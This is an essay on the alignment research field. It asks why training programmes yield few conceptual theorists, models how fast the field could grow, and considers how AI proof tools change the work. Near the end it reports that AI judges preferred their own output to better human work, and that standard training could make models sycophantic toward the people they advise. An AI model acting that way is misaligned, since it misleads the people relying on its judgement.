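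But people can learn a good deal without a paradigm. Soares got the mathematics he needed from MIRI's reading list, and applicants to Demski's stream can now study logical induction, which did not exist when Demski started. PIBBSS fellows in 2022 did comparatively well on general questions about minds and agents, which have few agreed methods. The hard part seems to be teaching people to choose the question, which none of these examples involved.

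Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who commented on AFFINE's plans, has tried to teach that. He warns beginners in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, written under the name tsvibt, that no list of the core problems exists and that reading everything in the field would not give them one. He advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied moves without pointing to the next foothold. He also recommends a concrete exercise, in which beginners take complete proposals for a safe AI and work out why each would fail. He suggests they do this for perhaps five proposals before anything else, and five or ten times as often as they otherwise would.

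This resembles the game ARC played with its entrants, and Shimi wished he had done more of it at Refine. Three experienced people arriving at much the same exercise is mildly encouraging. But tsvibt says the success of his own mentoring is unknown, and nobody has compared trainees who did the exercise with trainees who didn't.

### Rare ability

MIRI's history fits this explanation best. Garrabrant, who contributed to its three best-known successes, found logical induction within about a year of joining, far too soon for any course to have contributed much.

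How rare the ability is depends on the standard. If one applicant in 500 has it, and a programme admits 80% of those who do and 5% of everyone else, about 3% of the people admitted would have it. MIRI eventually hired 18% of its 2013 workshop participants, so either it selected them far better than this, or the ability to do work that MIRI would pay for is much more common than one in 500. The ability to produce something like logical induction may well be that rare, since only one or two of the 69 participants showed it.

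If good people are rare, they should also be recognisable early. Some employers told Teichman that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but reduce research output. Such trials make sense if a strong candidate can be recognised within a month. A month would have been enough to identify Garrabrant, but perhaps not Demski, who was involved with MIRI for three years before joining full time. Those three years could have been training, or just a wait for a post.

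This explanation's weakness is that it fits almost any failure. If a programme produces no conceptual alignment researchers, one can always conclude that none of its participants had the ability. Testing the explanation would require measuring ability before the training starts, but applications to MATS predict even a mentor's rating a few weeks later rather poorly.

### Too few mentors

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in the 2024 discussion of *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, that agent foundations seemed especially short of good mentors, and he invited experienced theorists to get in touch. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field, describes a shortage that extends beyond theory, with a strong supply of young technical researchers and too few senior ones to guide them. Altair could not keep up with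 four fellows at Dovetail, and MATS had 39 theory applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026.

A shortage of mentors reduces the number of people who can take part, but yield is measured as a share of participants, so the shortage lowers it only if participants get too little attention. The evidence on that is mixed. Refine's five participants had Shimi as their mentor for twelve weeks, and none met his target. A few PIBBSS fellows did well without a mentor, but PIBBSS had picked them because they could work alone.

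AFFINE's organisers object to mentoring on other grounds. They believe that following one guide discourages the independence they want, and that explaining an idea to others forces people to rethink it. They still want each participant in future seminars to have a particular mentor to turn to. A count of researchers will also understate what AFFINE achieves, because several of its first 30 participants worked or wanted to work in governance or public communication, and never intended to become theorists.

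A lack of interested people may once have been a tighter limit than a lack of mentors. A theorist who took part in the 2022 exchange recalled a conference session on AI safety with about 12 discussion tables. Almost all were full, but the agent foundations table had two people. Four years later, 687 applicants selected MATS's theory track.

### Money, and what it comes with

A lack of money explains little of MIRI's low yield, because MIRI struggled to find researchers in 2016 when it had funds for them, and its theorists lost their posts in 2024 when it was still solvent. It explains more about what happens to people after they leave a job or training program. Demski had no funding a month after leaving MIRI, and one MATS alumnus found living on short grants too stressful.

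In the discussion of *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, Benson-Tilsen objected to the terms of funding. He assumed that a bright young person could not easily say, "I want to think about this problem from scratch for three years," and get a year's salary with the chance of renewal. He thought funders' preference for established directions reinforced itself, because nobody offers such grants, so few young people prepare for them, and funders then correctly observe that few candidates are available.

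Kidd replied that this sounded like a doctorate, which usually brings three to five years of pay and, under a relaxed supervisor, a lot of freedom. He doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would work for people without a mentor, useful feedback or colleagues. Benson-Tilsen thought doctoral students would still try to please their supervisors. He knew the work of about a dozen professors on one foundation's list of possible supervisors, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. A fellowship from the same foundation asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, a poor fit for researchers whose job is to work out what to specify.

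Both men have a point, and no programme has tried what Benson-Tilsen wants. Refine and the first Dovetail fellowship removed the need for savings, but only for months, not years. Dovetail's later offer of a full year for some fellows comes closer. The Alignment Project's large grants go mostly to established people. Kidd said he would consider funding a new version of Refine. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but thought a new conceptual direction takes about ten times as long to get going.

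### Drift towards easier problems

Wentworth offered a further explanation in a December 2024 essay on what had gone wrong with alignment research. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He attributed this partly to selection, because people who work on easy problems have results to show, and results attract money, attention and recruits. He also argued that newcomers would start to think about a central difficulty, see no way to begin, and then find a reason why some easier question mattered.

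Wentworth therefore wanted different recruits, with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. Someone who knows a lot of mathematics has more things to try on a problem that nobody has yet put into mathematical form, and so has less reason to avoid it. He also wanted people working on the hard problems to have their own community.

The drift is easy to find. Theory's share of MATS mentors fell as the programme grew, and a participant in the first MATS pilot, commenting on Conjecture's retrospective, remembered the pilot as more open-ended than the apprenticeships that followed. Linsefors went from Refine to interpretability. AFFINE's organisers blame the drift on funding and status, which both favour results that outsiders can understand, and on programmes that demand finished work within months. They argue that in an unsettled field, participants can meet such a deadline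 only by accepting somebody's framing of the problem too early. Their own remedy was to tell participants plainly what the seminar was for. This took little effort and it worked, but during a month when nobody's career was at stake.

Incentives can distort theory too. One reader of Leong's post thought that the forum where theorists publish their work rewarded them much more for attacking other people's frameworks than for proposing useful new ones.

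Wentworth's choice of recruits has less support. Fifteen of the 35 researchers at MIRI's 2013 workshops already had PhDs. PIBBSS recruits almost exactly the kind of people he describes, yet only two of its 12 projects in 2024 clearly belonged to agent foundations, and a mathematics professor in that group went into the theory of how neural networks learn. ARC has kept a statistical physicist and a complexity theorist on theoretical work, but it gave them an agenda to join. Strong mathematicians can clearly do theory, but there is no evidence in the record that they are less likely to drift to other work.

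Kidd replied to Wentworth that people choose experimental research because they see the alignment problem differently, and this is hard to rule out. A researcher might move from a hard problem to an easier one because they flinched from its difficulty or because they learned that the question was unproductive, and they may not know which.

A deeper reply is that outsiders can't tell in advance which problems are hard. Benson-Tilsen had made much the same accusation as Wentworth earlier in 2024, when he said newcomers should be warned that work within the current paradigm was "inevitably streetlighting". A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* compared trying to identify the hard problems now to planning for the hardest part of a mountain before reaching base camp. The part that looks worst from a distance may not be the part that stops the climbers. The commenter expected the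 most useful research to begin with a simple experiment that gave a surprising result.

Benson-Tilsen answered that argument can rule out whole lines of research at once. If any solution must deal with some feature of minds, and a line of research never deals with that feature, more of the same research will not help. He agreed that surprising experiments would be valuable if researchers were experimenting on the right objects, but he did not think today's language models were minds in the relevant sense. So the two mainly disagree about how much present models have in common with dangerous future ones. If they share a great deal, many of the people who drifted made a good choice, and a low yield of theorists is a smaller loss than Wentworth thinks.

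### Whether able people were right to leave

The research may be unpromising, in which case low yields are good news because fewer people are wasting their careers on it. This explanation has some weighty support. Open Philanthropy's reviewers criticized MIRI's theoretical work in 2016, and by 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected it to produce significant results soon enough.

Even tsvibt, who defends theory, can sound doubtful. To show how far the field has to go, he compares it to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like sketching the Moon with the naked eye. Agent foundations is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which eventually produces the calculus that rocket builders need, but only after a very long time. He thinks that stopping the development of more capable AI matters more than technical alignment, and that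 making people more intelligent would be a better investment.

This judgment is about speed, and it counts at least as strongly against the alternatives. Benson-Tilsen's impression was that MIRI saw hope in almost no existing alignment research. If so, the closure of its theory team is weak evidence on whether theory is worse than experiment. Researchers may reasonably leave a subject that needs 30 years if they expect dangerous AI within a few, or stay if they expect more time.

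The record doesn't show able people steadily leaving the field while they were still being paid. Critch and Taylor left MIRI when it had plenty of money, but they went to a university and to independent work, respectively. Larsen did leave for policy. Demski looked for ways to continue the same research after losing his salary, and Eisenstat found a funder for his. Those who stay have the most at stake in believing that the work matters, so their persistence is only modest evidence that it does. The clearest loss of faith in the work was among MIRI's leaders, and other people lost their posts as a result.

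The explanation also covers only part of conceptual research. Researchers have since tested some of the hypotheses in "Risks from Learned Optimization", so giving up on agent foundations is no reason to dismiss that paper. One theorist sympathetic to Wentworth's essay criticized MIRI for paying too little attention to earlier research and thought theory would do better alongside experiments designed to test it. On that view, MIRI asked good questions but was wrong to work in isolation.

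### The cases side by side

Most of the results fit several explanations, so the last column lists only those that a result makes noticeably more or less likely.

| Case | Whom it recruited | How it trained them | Result | Bearing on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI workshops, 2013 and 2015 | Mostly young mathematicians and computer scientists | Tutorials, then open problems alongside MIRI's researchers | 8 of 69 joined the research staff | Supports rare ability; weakens lack of money |
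| MIRI hiring drive, 2017–2020 | Mainly software engineers | Work on private projects | Hiring target nearly met, but the main project "largely failed" | Supports an unpromising programme; weakens lack of money |
| Refine, 2022 | Five people with unusual ideas, mostly from familiar circles | Twelve weeks with one generalist mentor | 0 of 5 on its own target; one later founded an agent foundations nonprofit | Slightly weakens lack of mentors; too small to separate the others |
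| MATS theory places | Applicants to a large general programme | About ten weeks under a specialist, with a possible extension | No separate figures for theorists | Waiting list supports lack of mentors as a limit on numbers; shrinking share of theory supports drift |
| PIBBSS | Scientists and philosophers from other fields | About three months, usually with a mentor | By its own estimate, 6 to 10 of 20 made interesting progress in 2022 | Weakens the claim that newcomers need a paradigm; later projects support drift |
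| Dovetail, 2024–25 | Beginners committed to agent foundations | Part-time research under one leader | No result that its leader thought merited a paper | Supports lack of mentors; weakens the need for savings as the main obstacle |
| AFFINE, 2026 | Thirty people, some from governance | One month, with much peer teaching | Too early to count researchers | Supports drift, and suggests that plain instructions reduce it |
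| ARC | Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists | Stated problems, a contest and visits of about ten weeks | Five full-time researchers, up from two | Supports the lack of agreed problems and standards as an obstacle |
| Alignment Project | Established specialists, mostly able to run their own research | Grants and advice | 60 projects, with no count of who stays | Could test lack of money if AISI tracks its grantees |

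## How many people a shift toward conceptual work could absorb

If AI systems take over much of the work of running experiments, some of the people who do it now may want to move into conceptual research. The number the field could use depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning how many newcomers it can supervise, judge and pay without the work getting worse.

### Headcounts

By one count, 68 organisations had the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical AI safety researchers in September 2025, roughly double an estimate for 2022. Four organisations devoted to agent foundations or similar theory accounted for 12 of them, or 2%. Both headcounts are too low, because the count misses most university researchers outside dedicated safety organisations, as well as theorists who work on their own. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and 2026.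 Of these, 27 were about agent foundations and 657 about interpretability, though theorists publish much of their work elsewhere.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a range of staff numbers for most research agendas. The ranges for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. The review gives no figure for agent foundations itself. Adding five largely conceptual agendas on how AI systems should fit in with each other and with human institutions raises the total to between 44 and 123.

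These sums are rough. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some people appear under several agendas. Demski, for example, is the only person named under one theoretical agenda and is also listed under agent foundations. Arb names 41 different people in its theory section but doesn't claim the list is complete. A few dozen full-time conceptual researchers therefore seems a reasonable estimate for 2025, before Resolution began hiring. For comparison, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

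### A model of growth

Suppose N established researchers each take k trainees a year. A share p of the trainees become independent, and a share q of those find posts. A share d of the established researchers leave each year. The following year there are N(1 + kpq − d) researchers, so the field grows at a yearly rate of kpq − d.

These values are illustrative. Suppose the field has 30 researchers (N), each trains two people a year (k), and 10% of researchers leave each year (d). In a cautious case, 10% of trainees become independent (p) and half of those find posts (q). Six of the 60 trainees then become independent and three find posts, replacing the three researchers who leave. In a favourable case, p is 30% and q is 70%, so 18 trainees become independent and 12 or 13 find posts. The field then grows by 32% a year and has about 69 researchers after three years.

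Suppose 300 people, about half of the technical researchers in the 2025 count, want to move. Both cases have only 60 places in the first year. Without growth, giving everyone a place takes five years, and even in the favourable case the last people start in the fourth year. About 15 of the 300 eventually get posts in the cautious case, and about 63 in the favourable one.

The favourable case is also too optimistic about speed, because it assumes that new researchers take on trainees immediately. If they wait two years, the field has about 52 researchers after three years, but only 32 are mentors. Finding places for all 300 then takes five years, as it would with no growth.

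The next table starts from the cautious case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Each mentor takes four trainees instead of two | 10% |
| 30% of trainees become independent instead of 10% | 20% |
| Everyone who becomes independent finds a post | 10% |
| Nobody leaves | 10% |

Because k, p and q are multiplied together, doubling any of them has the same effect. The share who become independent matters most in practice because it has the most room to improve. The share who find posts can only double from 50%, and departures can't fall below zero. A shortage of posts reduces growth more when training works well. If 30% of trainees became independent, for example, finding posts for all of them would raise growth from 20% to 50%. Giving each mentor more trainees is the quickest way to shorten the wait, but it may lower the share who succeed.

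### What the cases say about the inputs

Thirty mentors is a high estimate if there were only a few dozen conceptual researchers in 2025, since some of them were beginners and others didn't want to teach. AFFINE did find 19 mentors for its seminar, though some came only briefly.

PIBBSS had about 1.5 fellows per mentor in its first two years, Dovetail had three or four per leader, and Refine had five. These programmes lasted a few months, so a mentor could take more than one group a year. But there is no evidence in these results that larger groups did better. Two trainees per mentor a year is a reasonable middle value.

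The best figure for the success rate comes from MIRI's workshops, where eight of the 69 newcomers, or 12%, joined the research staff. Since they had to be both good enough and hired, this is an estimate of p × q. If 10% of researchers leave each year, it implies annual growth of about 13% with two trainees per mentor, or about 7% with 1.5. At those rates, 30 researchers would become roughly 37 to 43 after three years, much closer to the cautious case than to the favourable one. Several of the hires also took about two years or more, a delay the model does not include.

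PIBBSS estimated that six to ten of its first 20 fellows made interesting progress, which is best read as an upper limit of 30% to 50% on p. At Refine, one participant in five succeeded by a loose standard, and none did by Shimi's. No programme has published a figure for q. Resolution's funding has probably raised q more for experienced people than for beginners.

Departures are the least documented input. If 10% of researchers leave each year, half are gone in under seven years and about a quarter remain after 13, which is how long Demski has stayed. But people do not leave at a steady rate. When MIRI closed its theory team, several people lost their jobs in the same month, and in a field of 30, one such closure can cancel a year or more of growth.

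The Alignment Research Center's growth provides a small check on the two cases. It went from two researchers to five in a little under five years, or about 20% a year, which falls between them. With so few people, though, a single departure would change the rate a good deal.

### Experienced researchers who change direction

Most of these figures come from programmes for newcomers. The people who move to conceptual work because AI has taken over their experiments would be experienced researchers, so the figures may not predict well how they would do.

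They already know how to manage a project, abandon a failed idea and write up a result. Many have jobs and wouldn't need a new post if their employer let them change subject. They would also need less supervision, as PIBBSS found with its more experienced fellows.

AI tools may widen the gap. In its interviews of late 2025, MATS heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI agents than junior ones do. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code, while beginners often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. If the same is true of arguments and definitions, a shift toward conceptual work would favour people who already have good judgement. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Many of today's experienced researchers learned their trade in such jobs, so there may be fewer experienced people to recruit later.

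Experience with experiments may help less with choosing conceptual problems, because good experimenters have spent years learning from results, which conceptual work seldom provides. The closest precedent, MIRI's hiring of engineers, went badly, but it depended on one project that failed, so it is weak evidence about whether the recruits could have found problems of their own. ARC had more success with specialists from other fields, but it gave them an agenda to join. Nobody has measured p for a large group of experienced researchers who moved to conceptual work.

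The average success rate will probably fall as more people move, because those with the most interest and ability would tend to go first, and some have gone already. If 40% of the first 50 movers succeed but only 10% of the next 250 do, the first group produces 20 independent researchers and the second produces 25. Moving the second group uses five times as much research time for a similar gain.

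That loss depends on what the movers would otherwise have done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much time better models can free. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a time saving of 45%. If 620 researchers saved that much on all their work, they would free the equivalent of about 280 people, close to the 300 in the example.

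But the task was chosen because progress on it is easy to measure, and progress on much of a researcher's work is harder to measure. Researchers who can run experiments in half the time may also decide to run twice as many. Better models make an experimenter's time more productive, which is a reason to stay in experimental work as long as the experiments are worth running and still need a person.

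Experimenters could also do conceptual work without changing jobs. If 300 of them each spent one day a week designing better metrics or working out what their results imply about more capable systems, they would add the equivalent of 60 full-time people. They would keep their salaries and their feedback from experiments. The field would still need people to judge what they wrote.

### Room for people who do not set agendas

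The model counts only independent researchers, but a field also needs people who solve problems others have posed. In ARC's first contest, two researchers supplied work for about 160 such people, and the Alignment Project supports 60 projects at once.

Specialists can take up problems like the one in the Alignment Project's learning theory research area. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the need to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. A model can score well in training and still act unsafely when its inputs change, when someone chooses an input to make it fail, or when its reward was badly specified. Learning theorists have studied versions of this problem for decades, so they can begin with methods they know.

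If each of the 30 established researchers spent four hours a week supporting such people, at one hour per person, they could support 120 at a time. With the 60 trainees, that makes about 180 people, more than half of the 300. This would take up a large part of the established researchers' week and leave them less time for their own research. They would also have to find enough good problems, which can take months.

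Some supporting work takes very little of their time, such as explaining existing results, teaching, managing projects or looking for flaws in published proposals. A capable experimenter could do much of this within months, and would also find out whether conceptual work suits them.

Adding people to these roles may let each agenda-setter get more done, though it does not by itself produce more agendas. AI now provides some of the same help.

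### What AI can already do for a theorist

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. The conjecture, which dates from the late 1970s, is roughly that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent from a table of numbers. A few days earlier, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

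The division of labour between researchers and AI has also changed. In the same week as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

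This makes proofs in conceptual alignment research much faster to produce. Suppose a theorist spends 60% of their time on proofs and AI cuts the time each proof takes by 90%. The same work then takes 46% of the time, so 30 theorists can do as much as 65 could before. That is nearly what the favourable case achieved after three years of training people. The gain is smaller for researchers who write few proofs, and proving a theorem faster does not make it more useful if it rests on a bad definition.

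AI may also change who can do the work by making proofs easier to produce. MATS advises applicants to Demski's stream that a good philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. AI systems and proof checkers can now do much of both, but AI has done less to help mathematicians see which theorems are worth proving. The best new recruits may therefore include more philosophers than before, provided they know enough mathematics to tell whether a formal statement captures what they meant.

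Beginners may lose some good first projects, because AI now does well at tasks like extending a known theorem by imitating its proof, which one Dovetail fellow set out to do. Trainees would then get less practice on well-defined problems before having to choose a vague one.

AI is weaker at research where nobody can check the answer automatically. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their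 first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

These are close to the abilities that agenda-setters need, but the results do not show that AI cannot be original. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof of it used a completely new and bizarre construction. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. AI systems may come up with new ideas mainly where a proof checker can verify which ones work. Epoch's tasks and OpenAI's mathematics were also done by different systems, probably with very different amounts of computing, so this comparison is only suggestive.

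The weakness may not last either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Epoch's November results, 17 points above the best score in October, if the two sets of scores are comparable. Someone who joined a four-year queue for a training place today would start work at the end of 2030. By then AI systems might do most conceptual research, or human judgement might be the main constraint on it. The case for training people is strongest if they can contribute within a year or two, which again favours those with experience.

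### More proposals and the same few judges

AI has already produced mathematical results faster than people can read them. After OpenAI released 372 results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. She asked a model to state one part of the argument clearly, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. She could imagine a wonderful future for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help check and carry out their ideas.

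Many of those results came with a computer-checked proof, so mathematicians could rely on them before anyone understood them. There is no comparable check for a proposed definition of trust or honesty, so someone with good judgement has to read it.

The number of proposals could quickly exceed what established researchers have time to read. Suppose the 30 established researchers each spend five hours a week, 48 weeks a year, reading other people's proposals, and each proposal takes two hours. Together they can read 3,600 a year. If 300 movers each write one a month, reading them takes all of that time. If AI helps each mover write ten a month, nine out of ten proposals go unread, possibly including the best.

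AI can also do some of the reading, but it is better suited to rejecting proposals than to approving them. A person can usually check whether a flaw the model points out is real, but if the model finds none, it is hard to tell whether the proposal is sound or the model missed something. In ARC's game of proposals and counterexamples, beginners could therefore use an AI critic to discard ideas with obvious faults before meeting their mentor, who could then take more trainees without giving each of them worse advice.

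Using AI to choose between the proposals that survive is riskier. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same bias appears in conceptual research, an AI judge would favour proposals written by AI and penalise human authors for originality.

One answer is to train models specifically for conceptual reasoning, as one MATS stream is trying to do. Its rationale is that AI will soon do most of the important work, including alignment research, and that AI companies' usual training won't help much with questions that have no clear right answer. That training could even make models worse at such questions by encouraging sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic critic would be especially bad for a beginner without a mentor, who might spend months on an idea that an honest reader would have quickly rejected.

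This training competes with human trainees for experts' time, but it may need little of it. Rating all 1,461 arguments in Anthropic's test of conceptual reasoning, at ten minutes each, would take about 244 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. With the same hours, a mentor could give 24 fellows an hour a week each for ten weeks. Fellows may become judges themselves, but ratings can help test or train any number of models at once.

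A model trained on one expert's ratings could also repeat that expert's mistakes in its advice to everyone who uses it. A mentor with poor taste misleads only a few trainees, who may later meet someone who disagrees. Having several experts rate the same arguments independently would show where they disagree, but with three raters the work would take 18 weeks in total instead of six.
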